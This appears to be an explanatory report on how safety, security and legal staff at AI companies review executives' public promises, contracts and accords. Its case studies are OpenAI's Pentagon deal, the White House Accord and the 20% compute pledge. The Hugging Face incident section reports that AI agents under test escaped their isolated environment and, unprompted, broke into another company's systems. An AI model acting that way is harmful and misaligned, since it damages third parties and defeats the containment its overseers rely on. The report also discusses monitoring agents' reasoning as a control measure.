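# Internal review of executive commitments by technical and safety staff at AI developers

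## What executives promise and who inside an AI company checks it

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down and committing Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access to its systems. Sam Altman, who runs the rival company OpenAI, replied on X shortly afterwards that OpenAI would follow suit, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The only commitment in his four-sentence post, which appears in full in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk support Anthropic CEO’s call to pace AI development* (2026), is "we will do the same", and he named no evaluators, start date or systems. No public record shows whether OpenAI's safety, security or legal staff saw the post before it went out.

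The post is an example of an executive commitment, a promise by a chief executive or another senior leader that binds the company in law or in public expectation. An internal reviewer is an employee whose job includes checking decisions for technical, safety, security or legal problems. Banks, aircraft makers and space agencies have employed such reviewers for decades. AI developers started more recently, and their leaders often announce things faster than anyone could check them.

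Public expectation belongs in the definition because a promise can be strongly binding without being a contract. Ten days after Altman's post, OpenAI said outside groups would assess its models during training. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, pointed out that the company had named no partner and set no terms of access. Reporters were already comparing the plan with the post.

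### Four kinds of commitment

The first kind of commitment is a release date. The nearest well-documented example is Altman's statement in autumn 2025 that OpenAI would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, though that is a date for a capability, not a product. The second is a contract, such as OpenAI's agreement to supply the Pentagon. The third is a pledge of resources or access, such as Altman's statement in August 2024 that at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources would go to safety. The fourth is a joint accord, such as the White House Accord that six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026.

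Who can hold an executive to a commitment depends on its type. The other party to a contract can go to court. Customers, investors and staff who plan around a promised date can press the company to meet it, and governments and rival companies that saw it sign an accord can press it to comply. Often no one is in a similar position to enforce a pledge of resources, which makes it the easiest commitment to neglect.

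Forecasts and promises are also hard to tell apart. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the research-intern date on a livestream, and The Information treated it as a "very specific prediction". By the time the date arrived, it had become a target, which OpenAI announced it had met. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and judged its own success. Before anyone makes a promise like that, a reviewer can usefully ask how the goal is defined.

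### The Hugging Face incident

Many of the promises of late 2026 go back to an incident that July. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with some safeguards deliberately lowered, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) escaped the test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, and that OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and told the public on 21 July. Outside investigators later found the attack larger and more severe than OpenAI had first reported, and WVIA counted more than 15 US states that had opened inquiries. OpenAI promised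 tighter isolation and closer monitoring. In August, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it added a pause in some training and a rewrite of its safety framework, its published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before training or releasing a model. Amodei cited the incident as one of his two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down.

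### Too permissive and too generous

A promise is too permissive when it accepts a risk that the company should have turned down. Typically, an executive sets a launch date before the testers know what the model can do. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was then preparing, might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), then in force, required the company to halt further development of a model at that threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. If an executive had already promised customers Astra by a certain week, the executive would have committed the company, probably unknowingly, to breaking its own policy.

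An executive can also promise a safeguard that the company cannot or will not deliver, as Altman did in his September post, at least so far. On 16 November OpenAI named four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as its first embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its staff, models or records. They have much less access than an employee. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages, a researcher told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Apollo's team must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI may also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent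 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A bigger gap, which the blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check was the first job on Amodei's list for such evaluators.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff. This is a reasonable defence of a pilot scheme, but it does much less to justify the phrase "employee-like".

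Hardly anyone objects to a generous safety pledge when it is announced, but staff have to deal with the problems that follow. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up to keep much more capable future AI under control. After resigning in May 2024, he indicated that the team had not received the computing power it was promised, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. When Altman restated the pledge that August, he applied the 20% figure to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024). He set no period and did not define a safety effort, so outsiders could not tell whether the company had kept the pledge.

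Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a decent case that not every promise needs to be exact before an executive makes it. He compares early safety commitments to the first rough version of a software product. They are often vague and thinly justified, and companies will revise them, but waiting for rigorous ones could take decades. His condition is that everyone understands the commitment to be preliminary. Nothing in Altman's post marked his commitment as preliminary.

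An over-generous promise can also help the people trying to get it kept. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn of 2026, has described watching outside auditors haggle with the company over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was happening, given what Altman had said in public, and by his account nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI and this is only his side, but the terms the company later published are consistent with it. If a reviewer had narrowed the September post to "a short pilot with approved interviewees", the post would have been accurate, but Balesni would have lost the basis for his argument. Sometimes the right correction is therefore to find the people, money and system permissions needed to keep a promise, rather than to narrow it.

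### The reviewers and what they know

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to satisfy California and European Union rules, lists the people who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group (an internal group that recommends safeguards to the company's leadership), the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executives themselves. The list is a fair guide to the company's internal reviewers. Each of them, or someone on their staff, has information that a chief executive would not ordinarily see.

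Safety researchers study whether models do what their developers intend and whether anyone would notice if they didn't, so they know which problems remain unsolved. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that during research the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment, the training meant to make a model pursue its developers' aims, and so depends heavily on containment. An executive who wants to assure a customer that an agent will never exceed its instructions should consult safety researchers first.

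Evaluation teams measure what a model can do, so they know how long the tests take, which matters for any launch date, and how little a reassuring result proves. OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may draw out more. That qualification tends to be missing by the time the results reach a keynote speech.

"Employee-like access" is hardly a specification for a security team, because employees' permissions vary widely. Someone in sales has very different permissions from someone who trains models, and access to the most sensitive material, the numerical weights that make up a model, can require approval from more than one person. METR offered a workable definition in October, a month after the promise. Mother Jones quotes it as asking for the access that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. Security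 staff also know not to rely much on adjectives. When OpenAI disclosed the July breach, it described the place the agents had escaped from as "a highly isolated environment", according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026).

Policy staff deal with governments, so they are the most likely to remember what the company has already promised. The list of promises gets long. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) published a progress report on the voluntary commitments it had made at the Bletchley and Seoul AI summits. Promises on the same subject can also become inconsistent. Someone responsible for tracking them would have noticed that when OpenAI presented its November assessors as fulfilling the White House Accord, it did not mention Altman's pledge, which was seventeen days older and, in thezvi's reading, much stronger.

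In-house lawyers know which promises a court could enforce and which ones the law might forbid. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination between AI companies would be "legally challenging" without government support, and competition law generally disfavors agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Lawyers also check definitions, because an OpenAI executive's promise never to release a model that poses a severe risk could mean two quite different things. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company's separate framework for regulators sets a lower threshold, a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

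Internal audit is a unit that tests whether a company's controls work and reports to the board, not to the managers it examines. OpenAI's list does not include it. That omission is not improper in itself, since auditors usually avoid writing rules that they will later have to test. Their knowledge is mundane but valuable. For example, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the company had introduced monitoring of everything Astra does during a task, including its written reasoning. An auditor could sample tasks and check whether the monitoring was running.

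A board committee sits above all of these teams. At OpenAI this is the Safety and Security Committee, whose members know less about any one model than the staff do but can ask every team the same question. The value of such a committee depends on its independence from the chief executive. Engadget reported that the safety group OpenAI formed in May 2024 was led by board members who included Altman, the chief executive.

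All these people can still miss a promise, because the formal procedures apply to models. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has steps for assessing and deploying models and for amending the framework itself, but none for a chief executive's public pledge. Companies can close gaps like this. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) found that rules for models used only inside AI companies appeared to be absent, and proposed a dedicated oversight board and a review team. By November 2026, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release.

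### Advising, delaying and refusing

A reviewer's knowledge makes little difference without some power to act on it. The weakest power is advice, which an executive can read and ignore. A stronger one is a decision right, the recognised authority to approve, delay or refuse something.

Delay is often the easiest of these to use, because the reviewer only has to show that the evidence isn't in yet, not that the plan is wrong. After the July breach, OpenAI held up training runs until they met new security requirements. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long the fixes took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". A long enough delay amounts to a refusal when a date has been promised, but neither delay nor refusal helps once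 a post is public.

A reviewer who refuses a commitment is saying that the promised action should not happen on any date. Safety frameworks provide some grounds for refusal. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations and arrangements for accountability among the features these policies share. However, a company can edit its own framework, which makes it a weaker basis for refusal. On 9 September 2026, Lehane promised that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its *Preparedness Framework* required. OpenAI was rewriting the framework at the time, so a careful reviewer would have asked which version he meant.

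A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. The people who want to go ahead have to make it. Without one, the reviewer tends to end up having to prove danger. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, called safety cases "an aspirational north star". Seven weeks later, the company listed them among the processes it had introduced. Both statements can be true if the early versions are modest, but an executive who tells a regulator "we have safety cases" should know whether the company's are still at that stage.

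A reviewer's refusal may not be final. Companies generally allow for an override, which is a decision by a more senior person or body to proceed against a reviewer's recommendation. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership can reject them. An override can be proper, since reviewers make mistakes and some risks are worth taking. It differs from skipping review because someone senior has heard the objection and chosen to proceed anyway.

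## Getting a commitment to reviewers before it is made

A lawyer or safety researcher who dislikes a phrase in a contract can ask for a different one while the contract is still a draft. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document, obtained through a records lawsuit, in which the US military sought an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that would seldom turn down a request. According to *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026), OpenAI says it had the phrase removed before signing. It is unclear who objected to the phrase, or which of the company's Pentagon agreements the draft belonged to.

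Once a commitment is signed, editing it requires the other party's consent and perhaps a public explanation. Staff can still advise on how to interpret it, try to repair its wording, or recommend withdrawing it. All of these get harder as customers, governments and colleagues start to rely on what the executive said.

### What starts a review

Safety frameworks do little to get a commitment reviewed before it is made, because they usually call for review when a company develops or deploys a model, not when an executive plans to promise something. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full assessment once a model had used four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 covered new frontier models and significant changes in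 how the company deployed an existing one, such as releasing its weights.

A move onto classified military networks might count as a significant change of that kind. But deployment comes after signing, so the review could begin when the company is already under contract. These policies are built around models for good reason, since models are the source of the danger and can be tested.

### The Pentagon contract, day by day

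OpenAI had recently shown that it could take its time over military work. On 9 February 2026 it announced that US military staff would get ChatGPT through GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI service. Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had deliberated for months over whether its employees would accept this. It agreed to "all lawful uses", as the Pentagon required, but supplied the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with the standard guardrails. OpenAI had long planned to do "non-classified work only", Altman later said in a public question session excerpted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*, but that plan changed within a week.

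Anthropic was then the only AI company with models running on the Pentagon's classified systems. It wanted contractual guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused to let a contractor limit its lawful use of the tools. *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart* (Frenkel, Metz and Barnes) reports that on Tuesday 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to compromise. If Amodei did not, Hegseth would label the company a "supply chain risk", a designation the government had previously reserved for foreign firms.

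On Wednesday, Altman discussed a deal of his own with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official running the Anthropic talks. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* says Altman called Michael. But Michael told the New Yorker that he called Altman and that he "needed to hurry and find alternatives", according to Hvylya's *Altman swoops in on Pentagon contracts hours after Anthropic defies Hegseth*. Within a day they had a rough framework, under which OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes and won the right to put its own technical guardrails on the models.

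Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that employees of OpenAI and Google signed a letter the same day urging their executives to resist Pentagon pressure. The OpenAI signatories were trying to influence a position that Altman had probably already settled in outline.

On Friday 27 February, Altman said publicly that he shared Anthropic's red lines. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump posted an order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Soon afterwards Altman told a meeting of all OpenAI staff that an agreement with the Pentagon was emerging, according to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026). He said the government would not force a model to do a task it refused and was willing to write OpenAI's red lines into the contract. Hegseth carried out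 his threat against Anthropic at 5:14 p.m. At about 10 p.m. Altman was still settling the last details with Michael by phone, after which he announced the deal on X. Employees who first heard of the deal at the staff meeting had about six hours to object before it was announced, and its terms were still being settled during that time.

The next day OpenAI published part of the contract, and Altman conceded in the question session that the deal "was definitely rushed, and the optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*). On Monday he wrote to employees that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). By Tuesday he was calling the rush a "mistake". He mostly regretted how the deal looked and how he had communicated it, but the amendments OpenAI announced that Monday changed the deal's substance.

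### What the amendment changed

The published wording protected Americans' "private information", but Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out on Sunday that the contract did not explicitly prohibit collecting the location records, browsing histories and financial details that data brokers legally sell. Anthropic's talks had already broken down over this issue two days earlier, when Michael asked for permission to analyse commercial bulk data on Americans and the company wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon would not do so.

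OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gives both versions.

| | Original, published 28 February | Amended, 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited activity | "unconstrained monitoring" | "domestic surveillance", which the Pentagon understands to include "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" |
| Data covered | "private information" | Also "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" |
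| Qualification | "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of laws and directives | "Consistent with applicable laws", and only where the use is intentional |
| Military intelligence agencies | No exclusion in the published clauses | A Pentagon assurance, outside the quoted clauses, that agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |

"Unconstrained" was the weakest word in the original, since nearly any rule on monitoring could count as a constraint. The amendment dropped it but added "intentionally" and "deliberate", which leave room to argue about Americans whose data the military collects while looking for someone else. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the new surveillance language "a significant improvement", but added that the amendment did nothing about autonomous weapons (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

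On Saturday Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said, "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets". By Monday the company had a clause against using such data for domestic surveillance. Perhaps the Pentagon would have accepted the clause all week and nobody pressed for it, or perhaps only the public backlash made it willing to agree. Either way, OpenAI had to go back and ask, and the two sides had not formally signed the new language when Axios reported it. OpenAI was probably lucky that the Pentagon had just cut off its only supplier of AI for classified systems, because a customer with more choice could have refused to reopen the contract.

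OpenAI said it moved quickly to calm a dispute that threatened the whole industry, and it asked the Pentagon to offer rival developers the same terms. It argued that control over deployment protects people better than contract language does. The models would run only in the cloud, behind safeguards that OpenAI operates, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved. Altman said that if he could have only one, he would take technical safeguards over documents. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, thought Anthropic had "unrealistic expectations for the contract stuff", since any supplier depends to some extent on how the Pentagon reads the terms.

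That is a serious argument, but it makes early technical review more necessary. OpenAI was confident that a cloud-only deployment could not power fully autonomous weapons, because those need models running on the weapon itself. According to The Decoder's summary of The Atlantic's account, Anthropic had considered and rejected the same arrangement, reasoning that a drone in a combat zone can connect to a distant data centre. Which company was right is an engineering question that engineers needed to review before the Friday night phone call.

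A slower reading would also have revealed a mismatch between the red lines and the contract. OpenAI's stated red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The published clause is narrower, barring the system only from "independently" directing such weapons, and only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". In July, OpenAI was still describing its contracts as containing the broader version, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

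### Who saw the text

Public accounts identify only a few of the people involved. Altman negotiated with Michael. Mulligan and Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, spoke at Friday's staff meeting, and Mulligan later used "we" when describing the negotiating choices. Mulligan had held senior posts at the Pentagon and the Justice Department, so someone with relevant expertise was close to the deal, though her job is to build such partnerships. Altman said that OpenAI and the Pentagon "got comfortable with the contractual language". No source shows whether the Safety Advisory Group, the board's Safety and Security Committee or any in-house lawyer reviewed the wording before he announced the deal. A review may have taken place without being reported, since companies rarely publicise legal review.

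Researchers' later comments suggest that many were learning about the contract at the same time as the public. Noam Brown, a well-known OpenAI researcher, posted what Mulligan had told him about the contract's scope, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026). After the amendment, he wrote that it had become clear "over the weekend" that the original language left legitimate questions unanswered, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*. Leo Gao, who works on alignment, called the contract's apparent extra restrictions "window dressing". Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety, wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the amended text, according to Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. OpenAI said government rules prevented it from publishing the full contract because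 the contract concerned a classified system.

People who accepted military work complained about the haste, as did people who rejected it. Caitlin Kalinowski, the hardware leader who resigned over the deal, agreed that AI has a role in national security and called her objection "a governance concern first and foremost", according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026).

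### The White House Accord

Seven months later, six companies agreed to a joint safety commitment in five days. The White House held a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on Thursday 24 September (*Inside Trump's Xi dinner*, The News International, 2026). *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to House speaker Mike Johnson and discussed concerns over AI regulation with him. Zuckerberg then spoke to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about principles that the big companies could all accept.

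Zuckerberg sent a draft to other executives before a White House lunch on Tuesday 29 September, and Huang gathered support for it. Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Trump signed it that Tuesday, as did Zuckerberg, Huang, Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on behalf of their companies. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign, so a guest could evidently leave without committing.

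Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the signatories said developers of frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should also ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
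2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text has no penalties or timetable, and it leaves open who chooses the outside auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) pointed out. Trump called the agreement "morally binding".

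Only two full working days separated the dinner from the signing, and the other companies must have received the draft partway through that period. No published account shows whether safety, security or legal staff at any of the six reviewed it. The one-page statement of principles left every company plenty of freedom, which is a fair reason to think it didn't need much review. But someone at each company still has to decide what makes an auditor "independent", now that the chief executive or president has signed. A reviewer with a day's notice could have asked for a definition or a start date, or warned that the company had no unit capable of doing the second layer.

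### Reykjavik, October 1986

Governments have the same difficulty, with larger staffs and higher stakes. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. On the last afternoon, the American side offered to halve both countries' strategic arsenals within five years and eliminate all offensive ballistic missiles within ten. Richard Perle of the Pentagon and Robert Linhard of the National Security Council staff had drafted the offer in a bathroom. According to the official American record, Reagan went further and said he would be happy to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev replied that they could do that. The talks then collapsed over Gorbachev's demand to confine Reagan's planned missile defences to the laboratory.

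Reagan had raised the elimination of ballistic missiles in a letter to Gorbachev that July, so the idea was not entirely improvised. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, had not studied whether the country could safely eliminate them in ten years. Ballistic missiles carried most of America's strategic warheads, and NATO relied on nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet conventional forces.

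Admiral William Crowe, the chiefs' chairman, recalled in his memoir *The Line of Fire* (1993) that he told Reagan at a White House meeting on 27 October that the chiefs thought the proposal would pose high risks to national security. By his account, Reagan replied with warm praise for the armed forces and did not address the objection. Crowe may have overstated his own courage in the memoir, but the written record supports him on the order of events. On 3 November, three weeks after making the offer, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 250, which instructed the chiefs to plan a safe transition to a world without offensive ballistic missiles.

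If Gorbachev had accepted, the chiefs would have been planning how to carry out an agreement they considered dangerous, but the proposal faded. Reagan met Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, at Camp David in mid-November. Their joint statement gave priority to halving strategic weapons and limiting intermediate-range missiles, and left out eliminating ballistic missiles.

Some historians would object to treating Reykjavik as a warning. The conversation there helped lead to the 1987 treaty that abolished a class of nuclear missiles, and the chiefs might well have talked Reagan out of much of what made that treaty possible. Prior review sometimes stops a good idea. The risk is smaller if reviewers see only what the leader is about to offer, and the leader remains free to explore ideas in conversation.

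### Intake rules

Intake rules set out when a proposed commitment must go to reviewers and how it gets to them. Without these rules, review depends on whether an executive thinks to ask for it.

The rules need a trigger that an executive can recognise in the middle of a conversation, as Tesla's experience suggests. In 2018 its chief executive, Elon Musk, settled a lawsuit that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had brought over his posts about taking the company private. The settlement required Tesla to approve in advance any post of his that could contain "material" information. Within months he and the regulator were disputing whether a car production figure was material. In April 2019 they agreed on a list of specific topics that needed approval, including production figures.

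An AI developer could make a similar list:

- a release date, or a date for reaching a capability
- an amount of money, computing power or staff time
- access for outsiders, such as Altman's September pledge to evaluators
- a government or military customer
- an assurance that a model cannot or will not do something
- a joint statement with competitors

A threshold based on revenue would work badly. OpenAI put the value of its Pentagon contract at "a few million $", according to Slashdot, against more than $20 billion in revenue. The trigger should also apply at the first serious discussion of terms. For the Pentagon deal that was Wednesday's call, and for the Accord it was when Zuckerberg's draft reached each company. A broad list will produce false alarms, so reviewers will spend time on harmless speeches, and executives may start to treat the process as a formality.

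A minimum notice period gives reviewers time to read. Ten working days would be comfortable, but would have ruled out both the Pentagon contract and the Accord. Two working days might be a tolerable minimum for a short text. Outsiders who saw only a few paragraphs of the Pentagon contract found the gap on commercial data in about a day, so even a brief pause can help a lot. But two working days from Thursday's framework would have run into the following week, past Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic, and Michael was in a hurry to find a replacement, so OpenAI might have lost the contract. A company that adopts a notice period has to accept that it will occasionally lose a contract.

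Conditional wording lets an executive announce a commitment early without making it final. On that Friday night Altman could have announced an agreement in principle, "subject to review of the final text by our safety and legal staff". If his aim was to ease tensions, that might have worked nearly as well. Reagan could have proposed that both sides study eliminating ballistic missiles. The condition has to be real, however. If reviewers never change anything, other parties will learn to ignore the phrase. An executive who uses conditional wording also gets less credit for acting decisively, and may lose a nervous customer to a rival who will sign that night.

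Limiting who may sign commitments guards against an executive who forgets or dislikes the review rules. In US federal procurement, only a contracting officer can bind the government, and only within the limits of a written warrant, so a general's informal promise does not bind it. A company could require a second signature on government contracts and joint accords, from someone who confirms that the reviewers have seen the text. The rule should cover everyone who can speak for the company, since Brockman's signature bound OpenAI just as Altman's would have. Posts are harder to control because a chief executive can publish them without a countersignature. For those, the company has to depend on the trigger list and on somebody in the communications team being willing to ask about review. Signing limits slow negotiations and can make a chief executive look less powerful to the other side. The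 limited authority can be useful, because a negotiator who lacks the authority to concede is harder to push, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

Some deals cannot wait, so the rules also need an emergency route. A lawyer, a safety researcher and a security specialist could be on call to read a text within hours and approve it for a limited time, with a full review to follow. For military work, they would need security clearances in advance. OpenAI's contract already provided for cleared safety researchers to help oversee the deployment, and people like them could read the next contract before anyone signs it. Any deal can look urgent to the person negotiating it, so the route could be overused. A company can discourage this by reporting each use to the board and by letting the approval lapse if the full review does not take place.

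Secrecy is the other reason executives give for involving few people, and it is a reasonable one. Fortune had a source from OpenAI's Friday staff meeting, and a summary of what Altman said there, by the end of that day. If executives tell the whole company about a live negotiation, the other side will probably hear about it. Three reviewers bound by confidentiality pose a much smaller risk, though they can miss problems that a specialist outside the group would spot.

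## Checking whether the company can keep the promise

Reviewers can check a short promise in two working days if they don't spend that time debating whether the idea is good. They first need to work out what the company would have to do, by when, and whose time it would take.

### From a promise to a finding

The check has four steps:

1. Rewrite the promise as claims that someone could later find to be false.
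2. Name the resources, time and people that each claim needs.
3. List what nobody knows yet, and who could find out.
4. Return one of four findings: can be kept, can be kept with changes, cannot be kept, or cannot yet be judged.

Rewriting the promise so that it can be checked takes the most skill. A decent test is whether one of the company's critics and one of its lawyers, reading the same records a year later, would agree on whether it had kept its word. They could argue for a long time about Altman's "we will do the same", but hardly at all about "by 31 December, two outside organisations will have accounts on our internal systems, with the permissions of a junior safety researcher". A reviewer proposing that version would have to make up the date, the number and the permissions. Altman might have rejected all three, but he would then have had to say what he did mean.

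Reviewers should identify by name the people needed to keep the promise. A company might employ forty evaluators but have only two who can judge whether a model gives real help with a pathogen, and both could be busy with another launch. Safety reviewers should check computing power just as carefully, by asking the staff who know which chips are free, who tend to work in infrastructure and finance.

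The list of unknowns helps an executive decide whether waiting is worthwhile. It makes sense to wait for a test result that is due on Thursday. But if nobody knows how to measure something on the list, waiting achieves little and the promise probably needs rewording.

Some promises are easy for a company to keep because they mainly require it not to do something. For example, in July 2024 OpenAI told US senators that, with narrow exceptions, it would not enforce agreements barring current and former employees from criticising it (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). By contrast, no developer can currently keep a promise that an AI agent will never exceed its instructions.

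"Cannot yet be judged" is the finding people are most likely to misuse. A cautious reviewer can use it to avoid making a judgment, and a hurried executive can take it as approval. The reviewer should therefore state what evidence is missing, who will get it and by when, and the executive should not make the promise until then. Sometimes the finding is clearly right. When METR (2026) measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the data. An executive who wanted to promise a customer that the model's abilities stayed below some level could not have relied on that result.

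### The 20% pledge

OpenAI's best-known pledge of resources shows what the rewriting step can catch. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to be led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment, the problem of making AI systems much smarter than humans follow human intent. "Compute" is computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs.

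The announcement gave no schedule, and its wording is ambiguous. "Secured" could mean chips already running or chips under contract. "To date" limits the amount to what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but the phrase was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left it out and reported the pledge as 20% of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a share of everything the company would acquire until 2027.

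According to a source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody ever gave the team a clear method for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI meant to deliver the bulk in the fourth year, a small allocation in the first would not have broken the pledge. The team got its share through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity, but senior managers routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer,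 took part in the decisions. Five sources said that access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and Altman returned, while one said it had been a problem from the beginning. All of them spoke anonymously, though their account fits Leike's public complaint after he resigned.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Two months later, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five senators asked whether the company would honour its commitment of "20 percent of its computing resources" and, if not, what percentage safety research was getting. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that the company was upholding the commitment. He described it as at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured", over a multi-year period, and said it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across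 our company". He did not say what percentage safety research was getting. In a post the next day, reproduced by NDTV, Altman referred only to "the computing resources", omitting the "had secured" limit that Kwon had restored.

Kwon had a point about the team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute, so it never strictly promised all the chips to one group. His wider claim is harder to reconcile with the announcement, which described the new team's work as additional to OpenAI's existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet part of the pledge by doing what it was already doing.

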